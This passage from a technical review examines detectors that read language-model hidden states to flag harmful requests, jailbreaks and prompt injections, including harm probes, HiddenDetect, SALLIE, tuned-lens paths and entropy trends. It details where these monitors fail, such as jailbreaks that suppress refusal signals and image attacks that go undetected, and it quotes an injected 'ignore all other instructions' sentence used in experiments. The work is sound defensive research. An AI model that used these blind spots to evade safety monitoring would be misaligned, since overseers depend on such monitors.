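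In one example, Li and Harris took a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and replaced its last-token hidden state at layer 16 with the one from a request about exploiting such flaws. The model began with "I am not capable of providing tutorials", then explained how to repair the flaws anyway. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. The substituted state carried a tendency to refuse, but the model still got the topic from the other positions in the prompt.

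### Representing harm and deciding to refuse

A hidden state represents harm if someone can tell from it that a request is harmful. It determines refusal if changing it changes whether the model refuses. A representation of harm can contribute to refusal. When Zhao and colleagues strengthened the harm direction, Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless requests. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the same change had much less effect on refusal than strengthening the refusal direction did.

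The harm and refusal signals are also more distinct at some layers than at others. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They were most alike around layer 12 (38% of the way through the model) and least alike between layers 20 and 28 (63% to 88%). Because the directions overlap around layer 12, a harm probe there may partly detect a coming refusal. Measuring the two separately requires reading deeper layers.

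Refusal may also depend on only a small part of what a model represents. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) swapped parts of the internal state between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3-7B. Swapping more of the directions related to morality kept increasing the effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusals stopped growing after a single direction, the one for harm. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B seemed to draw on broader moral content, so the result may not hold for chat models in general. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, could register harm and still be persuaded not to refuse.

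### What counts as a false alarm or a miss

Whether an alarm is correct depends on what the monitor is supposed to predict. Suppose a perfect detector of harmful requests flags 100 jailbreak prompts. All 100 alarms are correct if the goal is to find harmful requests. If the goal is to predict harmful answers, 92 are false alarms for the complete Llama 3, which refuses or otherwise answers safely, but only 58 are false alarms for FlexiDepth with the same detector. Anyone who evaluates a monitor needs to decide which goal it has, and to measure again how well it predicts harmful answers whenever the later layers change.

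A monitor that looks for a coming refusal misses the harmful requests that the model is about to answer, and it also flags harmless ones that the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads harm instead. At the last token of the user's request, it compares the hidden state h with the average states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples:

score = average over all layers of (cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average))

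The detector flags a request if the score is positive. Among harmful requests that the models had wrongly accepted, it caught 94% in Llama 2, 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Among harmless requests that they had wrongly refused, it flagged 0% in Llama 2, 22% in Llama 3 and 8% in Qwen2. It therefore corrects many of the errors that come from judging requests by whether the model refuses them, but it still misses over 40% of the harmful requests that the two newer models accept.

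Some of those misses happen because the model doesn't represent the harm. When jailbreaks used persuasion, the hidden states sometimes looked more like those of harmless requests, and the detector caught between 42% and 75% of these attacks. Moving the alarm threshold might catch more of them, but would probably cause more false alarms.

A harm reading has a clear advantage over a refusal reading when a model has been trained to stop refusing. Zhao and colleagues trained models on up to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then accepted new harmful requests, but their harm scores barely changed, so a monitor based on those scores would have kept working.

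Chua and colleagues found that a monitor has a second chance to detect harm while the model is writing its answer. They tested three types of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. One left the harm signal high at the end of the request but suppressed the refusal signal, one did the opposite, and one suppressed both. Over the first 32 tokens of the answer, both signals became strong again for the first two types and moderately strong for the third. By then, however, the model has started to produce harmful text, so hidden states no longer provide the early warning that made them attractive, and a classifier that reads the answer might do just as well.

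Chua and colleagues used the finding to train models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests, both at the end of the prompt and during the answer. This reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of 4.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.8 in Qwen2.5 7B, and the models also refused fewer harmless requests.

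## HiddenDetect: looking for refusal words in vision-language models

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *HiddenDetect* for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' harm detector, it turns hidden states into words. It applies the logit lens at many layers and raises an alarm if words typical of refusals score highly. It did well in the team's own tests, but in later ones it missed several kinds of attack almost completely.

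Attackers can send a vision-language model harmful requests through images as well as text. In one attack, FigStep, the image shows a harmful request as the title of an empty numbered list. The accompanying text only asks the model to fill in the list, so a filter that checks only the text misses the request.

### From refusal words to a score

Jiang and colleagues build the detector and score prompts as follows:

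1. Give the model harmful pairs of images and text, such as a picture of a weapon with the question "How to assemble this?", and collect the words that appear most often in its refusals.
2. Run the logit lens on these prompts at every layer, at the last token position. If a refusal-related token is among the top five and not yet on the list, add it. Repeat until hardly any new ones turn up.
3. Make a vector r with one entry per vocabulary token, which is 1 for the listed tokens and 0 for all others.
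4. Compute the cosine F_l between r and the logits at each layer l.
5. Average these cosines over six harmful example prompts and over six harmless ones, and take the difference at each layer. Keep the range from the first to the last layer where the difference is larger than at the final layer.
6. For a new prompt, add up the cosines over that range and flag the prompt if the total exceeds a threshold.

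With z_l for the logits after layer l, the cosine is

F_l = (z_l · r) / (length of z_l × length of r)

A diagram in the paper gives five cosines for a harmful query and five for a harmless one. Suppose they were the averages for the example prompts in a model with only five layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −0.001 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Harmless | −0.002 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
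| Difference | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

Only layers 3 and 4 have a larger difference than the final layer's 0.008, so the detector uses those two. The harmful query scores (0.015 + 0.020) / 2 = 0.0175 and the harmless one scores 0.0065. Any threshold between these scores separates the two queries. The division by 2 comes from the trapezoidal rule, which averages each pair of neighbouring layers before adding. A plain sum works about equally well.

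The cosines are small because r marks only 20 tokens, while LLaVA, one of the models tested, has about 32,000. If the average logit of the listed tokens equals the root mean square of all the logits, the cosine is √(20/32,000), or 0.025. A value of 0.020 is therefore a fairly clear sign that the listed tokens have high logits.

The dot product z_l · r is the sum of the 20 listed logits. If we ignore normalisation, it equals the dot product of the hidden state with the sum of the 20 matching rows of W_U. HiddenDetect is therefore close to a linear probe that takes its weights from the vocabulary instead of from training. But it uses the same direction at every layer, so it should fail wherever the hidden states aren't yet aligned with W_U.

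HiddenDetect needs labelled examples to build its word list and choose its layers, although Jiang and colleagues call it training-free. At least three of the six harmful examples have the same format as prompts in the test sets, so the chosen layers may suit those tests unusually well.

The word list includes refusal words such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "shouldn't", but about half of its entries, such as "criminal", "illegal" and "deadly", have to do with danger or crime. "Cannot", which the paper gives as a typical refusal word, isn't on the final list.

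### Results on four datasets

The tests covered three models and four datasets. XSTest contains harmful and harmless questions that look alike. FigTxt has harmful requests from FigStep as text, and FigImg has the same requests as images. MM-SafetyBench uses pictures of harmful text, generated pictures, or both. For the two image datasets, the harmless examples came from MM-Vet, a general test of skills such as recognising objects and reading text in pictures. The table gives the AUROC.

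| Model | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 |

GradSafe, a detector based on the model's gradients, had the next-best averages in the paper's table, at 0.798, 0.776 and 0.721. The preprint by Jiang and colleagues swaps the labels of the two image columns, but the published order fits their other experiments better.

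The near-perfect scores are hard to interpret because the harmful and harmless image prompts differ in more than harm. HiddenDetect's direction is fixed in advance, so it can't learn these other differences as a trained classifier can. They may still affect its scores, because the intermediate layers may decode to different words for a request for a list of steps than for a question with a one-word answer.

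HiddenDetect did worse on XSTest, a fairer test, than on FigTxt in all three models. Its XSTest score of 0.762 in Qwen-VL is not much better than the 0.73 that Tsatsos got from a text-only classifier, though Tsatsos split the questions differently. The word list may be part of the problem, since a harmless question about a crime could also bring up "illegal".

### The signal is strongest before the final layers

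In LLaVA, the selection step kept layers 16 to 29 of the language model's 32 (50% to about 91% of the depth). Jiang and colleagues also plotted individual FigStep and MM-Vet prompts by how strongly their logits aligned with r. In early layers, the harmful and harmless prompts overlapped. By layer 10 (31%), the harmful ones had shifted towards the refusal words, and the two groups were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24 (69% to 75%). In the final layer, many harmful prompts had lower refusal scores than harmless ones.

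HiddenDetect contradicts itself when discussing this plot. It describes harmful prompts shifting towards refusal, then states that benign queries have the stronger refusal projections at layers 22 to 24. If that were true, a detector that flags high scores would do worse than guessing on these prompts, but the AUROC for FigImg in LLaVA was 0.846. Harmful example prompts also had higher average cosines than harmless ones at every layer after the first few. The statement about layers 22 to 24 most likely swaps the two groups.

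Another experiment shows how much the choice of layers matters. It used MM-Vet for the harmless examples in all three datasets.

| Layers in the score | FigTxt | FigImg | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected layers only | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |
| All layers | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| All except the selected layers | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |

The published paper reports these figures as AUROC, while the preprint reports the same figures as the area under the precision-recall curve. Whichever is correct, the unselected layers did much worse, and adding them to the score made it less accurate. In LLaVA, these layers are the first half of the model and the last two layers. On FigImg, they scored 0.502, which is no better than guessing if the figure is an AUROC.

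Jiang and colleagues think the signal weakens in the last layers because the model has to balance safety against answering the request. A simpler explanation may be that these layers settle on one first word, and a refusal often starts with "I", which isn't on the list. As "I" becomes more likely, the listed words can become less likely even though the model is about to refuse.

HiddenDetect also tests whether the selected layers influence refusals. Multiplying the weights of layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA by 1.1 increased the model's refusals of harmless queries containing alarming words from 33 to 47. Multiplying them by 1.2 increased refusals to 49. So these layers affect refusals, but without the same test on early layers, the result doesn't show that they matter more than others.

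### Jailbreaks suppress the words it looks for

Refusal words are an odd thing to look for in a jailbreak, because jailbreaks weaken and delay the refusal signal. Jiang and colleagues compared direct harmful queries with jailbreak versions, and the direct queries had the stronger signal at all layers, with or without a generated picture. In the jailbreaks, the signal peaked later, close to the final layers, and a picture delayed it further. The later the peak, the more likely the attack was to succeed, though they show this with curves and don't give a correlation coefficient.

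HiddenDetect attributes the delay to extra processing. The model first has to work out what an indirect request is asking for, and if there is an image, it also has to combine it with the text. This is plausible, but the indirect wording probably matters more than the image, because adding a picture didn't bring direct queries down to the level of the jailbreaks.

HiddenDetect can still catch jailbreaks if they leave some trace of a refusal in the middle layers. There is some evidence that they do. Many of the harmful example prompts got past the models' defences, yet the harmful group still had the higher average cosines. But such an average can hide a group of prompts with no signal at all, and so can an AUROC. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the harmful prompts in a test. A detector ranks all of these above every harmless prompt, but does no better than guessing on the 20% that the model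 answers. Its AUROC is then

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

This is about HiddenDetect's average in CogVLM, but the detector in the example would be useless against attacks that succeed. Separate AUROCs for refused and answered prompts would show whether HiddenDetect has the same problem.

The words for danger and crime might detect harm as well as refusal, but HiddenDetect reads only the last token position, where Zhao and colleagues found that text models mainly encode refusal.

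The delay makes early layers even less suitable for this kind of monitor. At layer 10 of LLaVA, harmful prompts have only started to shift towards the refusal words, and the signal for a jailbreak with an image peaks much later. A monitor that stopped at layer 10 might catch some direct requests, which the model would probably refuse anyway, but it would miss many jailbreaks. Waiting until layer 29 still gives a warning before the model produces the first word of its answer, but saves almost none of the computation needed to read the prompt.

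### Later tests by other researchers

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared HiddenDetect with a new detector on LLaVA, CogVLM and the newer Qwen2.5-VL. HiddenDetect's average AUROC over five attacks ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across the models. In two of the models, its AUROC on one attack was 0.45 and 0.34, so it tended to rate those attacks as safer than harmless prompts. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which tests the same new detector, reports that methods based on a model's internals do better on average than those that use only inputs or outputs, but that hand-crafted rules often fail when an attack doesn't follow the pattern they assume.

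HiddenDetect did much worse in a comparison in *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026), a paper from the software company Intuit. The paper's own detector, also called SALLIE, compares hidden states without decoding them. It stores the hidden states of about 65,000 labelled prompts, roughly 20,000 of them malicious. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar stored states at each layer, computes the share that came from malicious prompts, and averages this share over a range of layers.

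It isn't entirely clear whether Azov and colleagues tested HiddenDetect as published. They write that it measures how far an input's hidden states deviate from a set of benign reference points, but the published method has no such points and compares logits with refusal words. They also say they ran the public code on LLaVA, so the mistake may be only in the description. Their thresholds, 0.305 for text and 0.401 for images, fit this explanation. These would correspond to average cosines of about 0.023 and 0.031 over layers 16 to 29, which are plausible for the published score but don't prove that they ran the method unchanged.

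The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed. SALLIE ran on two small vision-language models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5.

| Attack | HiddenDetect | SALLIE, Gemma 3 | SALLIE, Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions as text (StrongREJECT) | 17% | 20% | 39% |
| Text injections, HotelReview | 12% | 45% | 32% |
| Text injections, Dolly | 98% | 13% | 44% |
| Text injections, BoolQ | 99% | 17% | 20% |
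| Harmful requests in images (FigStep) | 100% | 24% | 0% |
| Image injections, VPI-Bench | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| Image injections, Astra | 97% | 100% | 0% |

HiddenDetect was slightly better than SALLIE at catching plain harmful questions, the kind that models usually refuse. Its failures on prompt injections are less surprising, because Jiang and colleagues designed it to detect jailbreaks. An injected instruction to do a different but harmless task gives the model nothing to refuse. It is unclear why HiddenDetect caught most of the injections in hotel reviews.

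Azov and colleagues summarise such results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

HiddenDetect had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of 0.31, for an overall F1 of 0.47. Its F1 was 0.65 on text and 0.11 on images. SALLIE's overall F1 was 0.84 with Gemma 3 and 0.87 with Phi-3.5, but 0.52 with SmolVLM2, a smaller model.

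The complete failure on FigStep can be consistent with Jiang and colleagues' AUROC of 0.846 for the same kind of attack in the same model. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that gave false alarms on at most 0.1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. For images, that set had 1,000 examples, so they could allow only one false alarm. If, for example, 15.4% of harmless prompts scored above every attack and the rest scored below, the AUROC would be 0.846, but any threshold with a false-alarm rate under 15.4% would catch no attacks. A monitor that checks millions of prompts a day needs a limit as strict as 0.1%.

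SALLIE's advantage over HiddenDetect doesn't depend on a looser threshold. In the final test, HiddenDetect raised no false alarms on the 460 harmless image prompts, while SALLIE on Phi-3.5 flagged 49 of them, despite a threshold that should have allowed almost none. A looser threshold would have let HiddenDetect catch more attacks. But with different settings, SALLIE on Phi-3.5 missed only 2.5% of the image attacks and raised no false alarms. SALLIE's thousands of labelled attacks probably explain more of the difference, and the choice of model could too.

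SALLIE also worked at depths where HiddenDetect's refusal words are of little use. On Phi-3.5, which has 32 layers, Azov and colleagues got their best results from layers 0 to 15 for text and 8 to 15 for images. On Gemma 3, the best layers were early for text but late for images. Some of the signal in the early layers may come from the format or wording of the attacks, as with Zhou and colleagues' classifiers. Azov and colleagues reduced this risk by testing mostly on datasets they hadn't used for training, though the text injections for training and testing came from different parts of the same collection.

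## Prompt injections and harmful requests: detectors that ignore the decoded words

HiddenDetect, which looks for refusal words, missed most prompt injections. A detector can avoid this problem by ignoring what the decoded words mean and using numbers from the readouts, such as how the probability of an answer changes from layer to layer, or how uncertain the lens is at each word of the prompt. In principle, this can work even in layers where the top tokens are gibberish. But anything unusual about a prompt, including its length and style, also affects these numbers.

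### Following the answers from layer to layer

Belrose and colleagues tried this in 2023 with the tuned lens. They gave Pythia-12B questions from nine multiple-choice datasets. To simulate a prompt injection, they added a sentence telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. The detector works as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean question and decode the hidden state after every layer.
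2. At each layer, record the log probability of every answer option. If there are only two options, record the difference between them.
3. Join these numbers into one long vector, the prediction path.
4. Fit an outlier detector to the paths of clean questions only.
5. Compute the path of each new question and flag it if it is too unusual.

Suppose a model has four layers and the answer is "yes" or "no". On clean questions, the difference between their scores might grow steadily, as in (0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 1.2). An injected instruction to print "no" might give (0.1, 0.2, −2.5, −6.0), which is unlike any clean path even though both answers are ordinary words.

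Belrose and colleagues used two standard outlier detectors. An isolation forest cuts the space of paths at random places until every path is alone. Unusual paths take fewer cuts, and the anomaly score reflects this:

score = 2^(−average number of cuts / expected number of cuts)

A path that takes the expected number of cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes hardly any scores close to 1. The other detector, the local outlier factor, measures how crowded a path's surroundings are:

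local outlier factor = average density around the path's nearest neighbours / density around the path itself

Density is roughly one divided by the distance to the nearest neighbours. If a new path is 3 units from the nearest clean paths, and those are 0.5 units from their own neighbours, its density is about 1/3 and theirs is about 2, so the factor is 2 divided by 1/3, or 6. An ordinary path has a factor of about 1.

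The table gives the AUROC for the local outlier factor, except in the last column, which is for a detector that decodes nothing. That detector scores the middle layer's hidden state with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector is from the average of the clean vectors, relative to how much those vectors vary in each direction.

| Dataset | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle hidden state |
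|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC-TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Detection with the tuned lens was perfect on five datasets. The logit lens did much worse on four of them, partly because of the choice of outlier detector. With an isolation forest, the logit lens scored between 0.78 and 0.95 on the same five datasets.

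Belrose and colleagues observe that detection was nearly perfect where the attack pushed the model's accuracy far below chance, as on BoolQ, where accuracy fell from 67% to zero. SciQ fits this pattern, since the model still answered 63% of the attacked questions correctly and the attack was hard to detect. MC-TACO is an exception, because the attack also sharply reduced accuracy there, yet the tuned lens reached only 0.68, or 0.74 with an isolation forest.

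The middle hidden state matched or beat the tuned lens on eight of the nine datasets. The prediction paths contained a clear signal, but decoding was rarely necessary to find it. A path covers every layer but keeps only a few numbers from each, while the hidden state has thousands of numbers from one layer. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two.

### The 2026 re-test

These results are from a model that is now very old, and a later experiment didn't reproduce the logit lens's poor performance. In August 2026, Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, adding a tenth dataset, LogiQA. They used up to 1,000 questions per dataset for the two smaller models and 200 for the largest. The table again gives the AUROC for the local outlier factor. The "five tasks" are those on which the tuned lens had been perfect in Pythia, and the trained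 lens is the smaller version of the tuned lens that Pettyjohn and colleagues developed to save memory.

| Model | Logit lens, five tasks | Logit lens, all ten | Trained lens, five tasks | Trained lens, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.995 | 0.844 | 0.997 | 0.834 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.995 | 0.920 | 0.997 | 0.893 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.999 | 0.862 | 0.997 | 0.889 |

The plain logit lens is now nearly perfect on the five tasks, and over all ten it beats the trained lens in two of the three models. A full tuned lens does no better, scoring 0.846 in GPT-2 and 0.898 in Llama 3 8B. Pettyjohn and colleagues think the large gap in the original experiment was specific to the Pythia models. That is plausible, but the experiments also differ in other ways. For instance, only the original prompts included solved examples.

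The averages over all ten tasks overstate how well the detector does on the harder ones. On the five tasks outside the easy group, the logit lens averaged only about 0.69 in GPT-2, 0.85 in Llama 3 8B and 0.73 in Llama 3.3 70B. Every lens was weakest on the knowledge tasks (both ARC datasets, SciQ and LogiQA). In the largest model, training a lens raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.80 on ARC-Easy and from 0.56 to 0.67 on SciQ.

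The answer format may explain why knowledge tasks are harder. In BoolQ or SST-2, every question has the same two answers, so clean paths look alike and an attack stands out. In SciQ, each question has its own options, and Pettyjohn and colleagues track the first token of each, which might be a common word in one question and a fragment of a technical term in the next. Clean paths then vary so much that an attacked one may not look unusual.

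It is also unclear how much the intermediate layers contribute. Pettyjohn and colleagues ended every path with the model's real output, which is the same whichever lens is used. The attack usually worked, and Llama 3 8B switched to the planted answer on a median of 93% of questions per dataset. If an attacked model is far more confident than usual, its output alone could reveal most attacks. Testing a detector on the final output alone would show whether the earlier layers add anything.

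Both experiments are also easier than real monitoring. The attack was always nearly the same sentence, which a text search would find. All the harmless test prompts were exam questions with nothing added, so a detector could score 1.00 by flagging any added sentence, even a harmless one. And a path requires a known list of answers, which doesn't exist when a model browses the web or writes emails.

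### Measuring uncertainty along the prompt

Entropy removes the need for a list of answers. It measures how spread out a probability distribution is, whichever tokens the probabilities belong to:

H = −(sum over all tokens v of p(v) × ln p(v))

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, it is 0.17. A readout has an entropy whether it is sensible or gibberish.

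Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used entropy to look for harmful requests. They applied the logit lens at every position of a prompt, at eight evenly spaced layers, and asked whether the entropy tends to rise or fall from the beginning of the prompt to the end. To measure this trend they used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of positions:

τ = (pairs in which the later entropy is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / number of pairs

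Tau is 1 if the entropy always rises, −1 if it always falls, and close to 0 if there is no trend. Take a prompt of five tokens. Nikolenko and colleagues leave out the last position, so there are four entropies, say 9, 6, 7 and 4, which form six pairs:

| Pair | Change |
|---|---|
| 9, 6 | falls |
| 9, 7 | falls |
| 9, 4 | falls |
| 6, 7 | rises |
| 6, 4 | falls |
| 7, 4 | falls |

One pair rises and five fall, so τ = (1 − 5) / 6 = −0.67. The sizes of the changes don't matter, so τ would be the same if the first entropy were 90 instead of 9.

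The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The harmless ones came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with an assistant, and from the harmless part of WildJailbreak. Pairing each harmful set with each harmless set gives six pairs. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 7B. Llama and Gemma were base models, so an upcoming refusal can't explain any signal in them.

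### Which layers carry the signal

The table shows the AUROC at each depth, averaged over the six pairs of datasets. "Trend" is Kendall's tau, and "average" is the mean entropy over the whole prompt. The exact depths differ slightly between models.

| Depth | Llama, trend | Llama, average | Qwen, trend | Qwen, average | Gemma, trend | Gemma, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
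| 11–14% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 25–28% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 39–42% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 53–56% | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 68–69% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 81–83% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 96–97% | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Nikolenko and colleagues highlight the results at about 69% depth, where tau did best on average across the three models. In the individual models, tau was most accurate at 81% depth in Llama, 56% in Qwen and 54% in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues chose the 69% depth using the same data they report results on, and they call the depth analysis exploratory.

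They also report that the signal weakens at the last layer. In their main results, tau fell from 0.80 to 0.72 in Llama between 69% of the way through the layers and the end, and from 0.80 to 0.46 in Gemma, slightly worse than guessing. In Qwen it hardly changed. The table above lists 0.55 for Gemma, a figure from the paper's appendix. None of the legible scores in the appendix is below 0.5, which suggests that the appendix uses whichever direction works better for each pair of datasets. If so, the weakest scores in the table are a little too high.

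Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend in entropy, measured by tau, is a more reliable signal than average entropy. At 69% depth, with prompts from UltraChat and AdvBench, average entropy scored 0.89 in Qwen, 0.67 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma, while tau scored between 0.79 and 0.83 in all three.

But the table shows that average entropy at the last layer reached 0.91 in Llama and 0.92 in Qwen, better than tau at any depth. This entropy is the model's uncertainty about each next word of the prompt, so anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can compute it without a lens. For these two models, reading intermediate layers to get tau made detection worse. Tau was clearly better than average entropy only in Gemma.

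A third measure, which Nikolenko and colleagues call monotonicity, did better still in Llama and Qwen. It scored 0.94 in both at 69% depth, but only 0.76 in Gemma. It also scored 0.93 in shallow layers, at 12% depth in Llama and 28% in Qwen. The most likely explanation for these shallow-layer scores makes them less encouraging for early monitoring than they appear.

### What else could cause the trend

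Prompt length alone could produce much of the signal. A model is usually very uncertain at the start of a text because it has no context yet. Suppose the entropy falls over the first five positions of every prompt and then moves up and down at random. Entropy falls across every pair that includes one of those five positions, and the other pairs cancel out. With 10 positions, 35 of the 45 pairs include one of the first five, so tau is about −0.78. With 100 positions, only 485 of the 4,950 pairs do, so tau is about −0.10. Tau would separate short prompts from long ones almost perfectly, even though the model treats both the same way.

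AdvBench requests are usually one short sentence, while UltraChat prompts can include whole paragraphs. StrongREJECT requests tend to be longer than those in AdvBench, and tau had its lowest score on StrongREJECT for every model and every harmless comparison dataset.

Monotonicity may depend on length even more. The main text defines it as the share of steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. The appendix describes it as the upward changes divided by all changes, which better fits the score given for one example prompt. Under the appendix's definition, the score gets closer to 50% as the prompt gets longer, for the same overall change in entropy. Suppose the entropy falls by 5 overall. If the ups and downs in a short prompt add up to 15, the upward ones make up 5 of that, or 33%. If they add up to 150 in a long prompt, the upward ones make up 72.5, or 48%.

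Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy, but they leave a comparison with a detector based on length or vocabulary for future work. Without that comparison, scores of 0.94 and above are weak evidence that the lens detects anything about harm.

Another problem is that the trend's direction varies between models. Harmful prompts were associated with falling entropy in Llama and Qwen but with rising entropy in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues estimated each model's direction on separate data and kept it fixed. They describe the method as training-free, but it still needs labelled prompts to find the direction. With the wrong sign, Gemma's AUROC of 0.80 would become 0.20. They warn that the direction may need rechecking after fine-tuning.

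The logit lens formula printed by Nikolenko and colleagues also leaves out the final normalisation. Without it, a longer hidden state gives more extreme logits and therefore lower entropy. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of 0.83. Doubling the hidden state's length changes them to 4, 2 and 0 and lowers the entropy to 0.44, though the tokens stay in the same order. They point out that tau does not depend on scale, but this helps only if every position changes by the same factor, and the first few hidden states are often unusually long. If their code follows the printed formula, tau may partly measure how hidden state length changes along the prompt.

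Most of the harmful prompts are plain requests rather than jailbreaks, despite the paper's subtitle, *Detecting Jailbreaks from Entropy Dynamics*. Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any prompt led to a harmful answer, and they did not test prompts designed to avoid the trend.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

For a harder test, Nikolenko and colleagues took their harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which has harmless requests on the same topics as its harmful ones. One asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, and another asks for a fictional biography of an identity thief. The AUROC for tau at about 69% depth collapsed:

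| Harmful prompts | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| HarmBench | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Monotonicity did no better, with averages between 0.35 and 0.44. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether it is harmful. They attribute the sharp drop in performance to overlap between the harmless and harmful prompts, and consider it less of a problem in practice because most people send routine requests.

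Overlap only partly explains these scores, because overlap alone would give scores of about 0.5. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean the detector tended to rate the harmless prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones. Length could explain this too. The harmless examples the paper quotes are all single sentences, such as "Write an email that prompts a user for their login credentials." In Llama, that prompt has a tau of −0.67, a steep fall. If such prompts are shorter than the StrongREJECT ones, a detector that responds to length would rank the two groups the wrong way round.

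The choice of harmless prompts also matters when the entropy is that of attention, which is high when a model spreads its attention over many earlier tokens. *TERM* (2026), a paper on defending against jailbreaks, measured this entropy in ten models and compared harmful prompts with school maths problems from GSM8K and with harmless instructions. With AdvBench as the harmful set, replacing the maths problems with instructions lowered the AUROC at many layers. The layers that still separated harmful from harmless prompts differed between models. With JailbreakBench as the harmful set, the signal in Llama 3.1 8B weakened in the middle layers and recovered in later ones, while in Qwen3-14B it was worse than guessing in much of the model.

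An entropy detector that can only distinguish harmful requests from maths problems may just be picking up on the wording. The XSTest pairs that Tsatsos used for linear probes would be a better test, but nobody seems to have tried the entropy trend on them.

### Waiting for the first five tokens

Instead of reading intermediate layers, a monitor can wait until the model has begun its answer and read the final logits. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, did this with four chat models and three kinds of jailbreak. Unlike entropy, their measure depends on particular words. It uses one list of phrases typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and one typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". At each step t of the answer they compute

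S_t = average of the 10 highest logits on the compliance list − average of the 10 highest logits on the refusal list

A positive value means that compliance is ahead. Park and colleagues used this value to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, not to recognise harmful prompts. All 720 prompts in this test were harmful, and a judge model rated 285 of the answers as successful attacks. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with those for entropy.

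| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| S before the first token | 0.680 |
| Average S over the first five tokens | 0.771 |
| Position at which refusal first takes the lead | 0.784 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.748 |
| Classifier trained on 13 features of S | 0.826 |

The first few tokens noticeably improve the prediction, but it is only slightly better than a simple phrase search. The pooled scores also overstate how well the measures predict the outcome for individual prompts, because success rates varied from 5% to 80% across the 12 combinations of model and attack. A score that ignored the prompt and ranked the combinations by success rate would reach an AUROC of 0.80, higher than any single measure in the table. Within combinations, the mean AUROC was 0.72 for the average over the first five tokens and 0.68 for the position of the first refusal lead. In Qwen2.5 7B, both measures performed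 close to chance on attacks that add an optimised string of tokens to the prompt.

Park and colleagues also turned the signal into a rule that stops an answer if refusal hasn't taken the lead within five tokens. The rule cut the share of successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%, but all of this reduction came from two of the three attack methods. The third, which spreads its manipulation over several turns of conversation, was unaffected in all four models.

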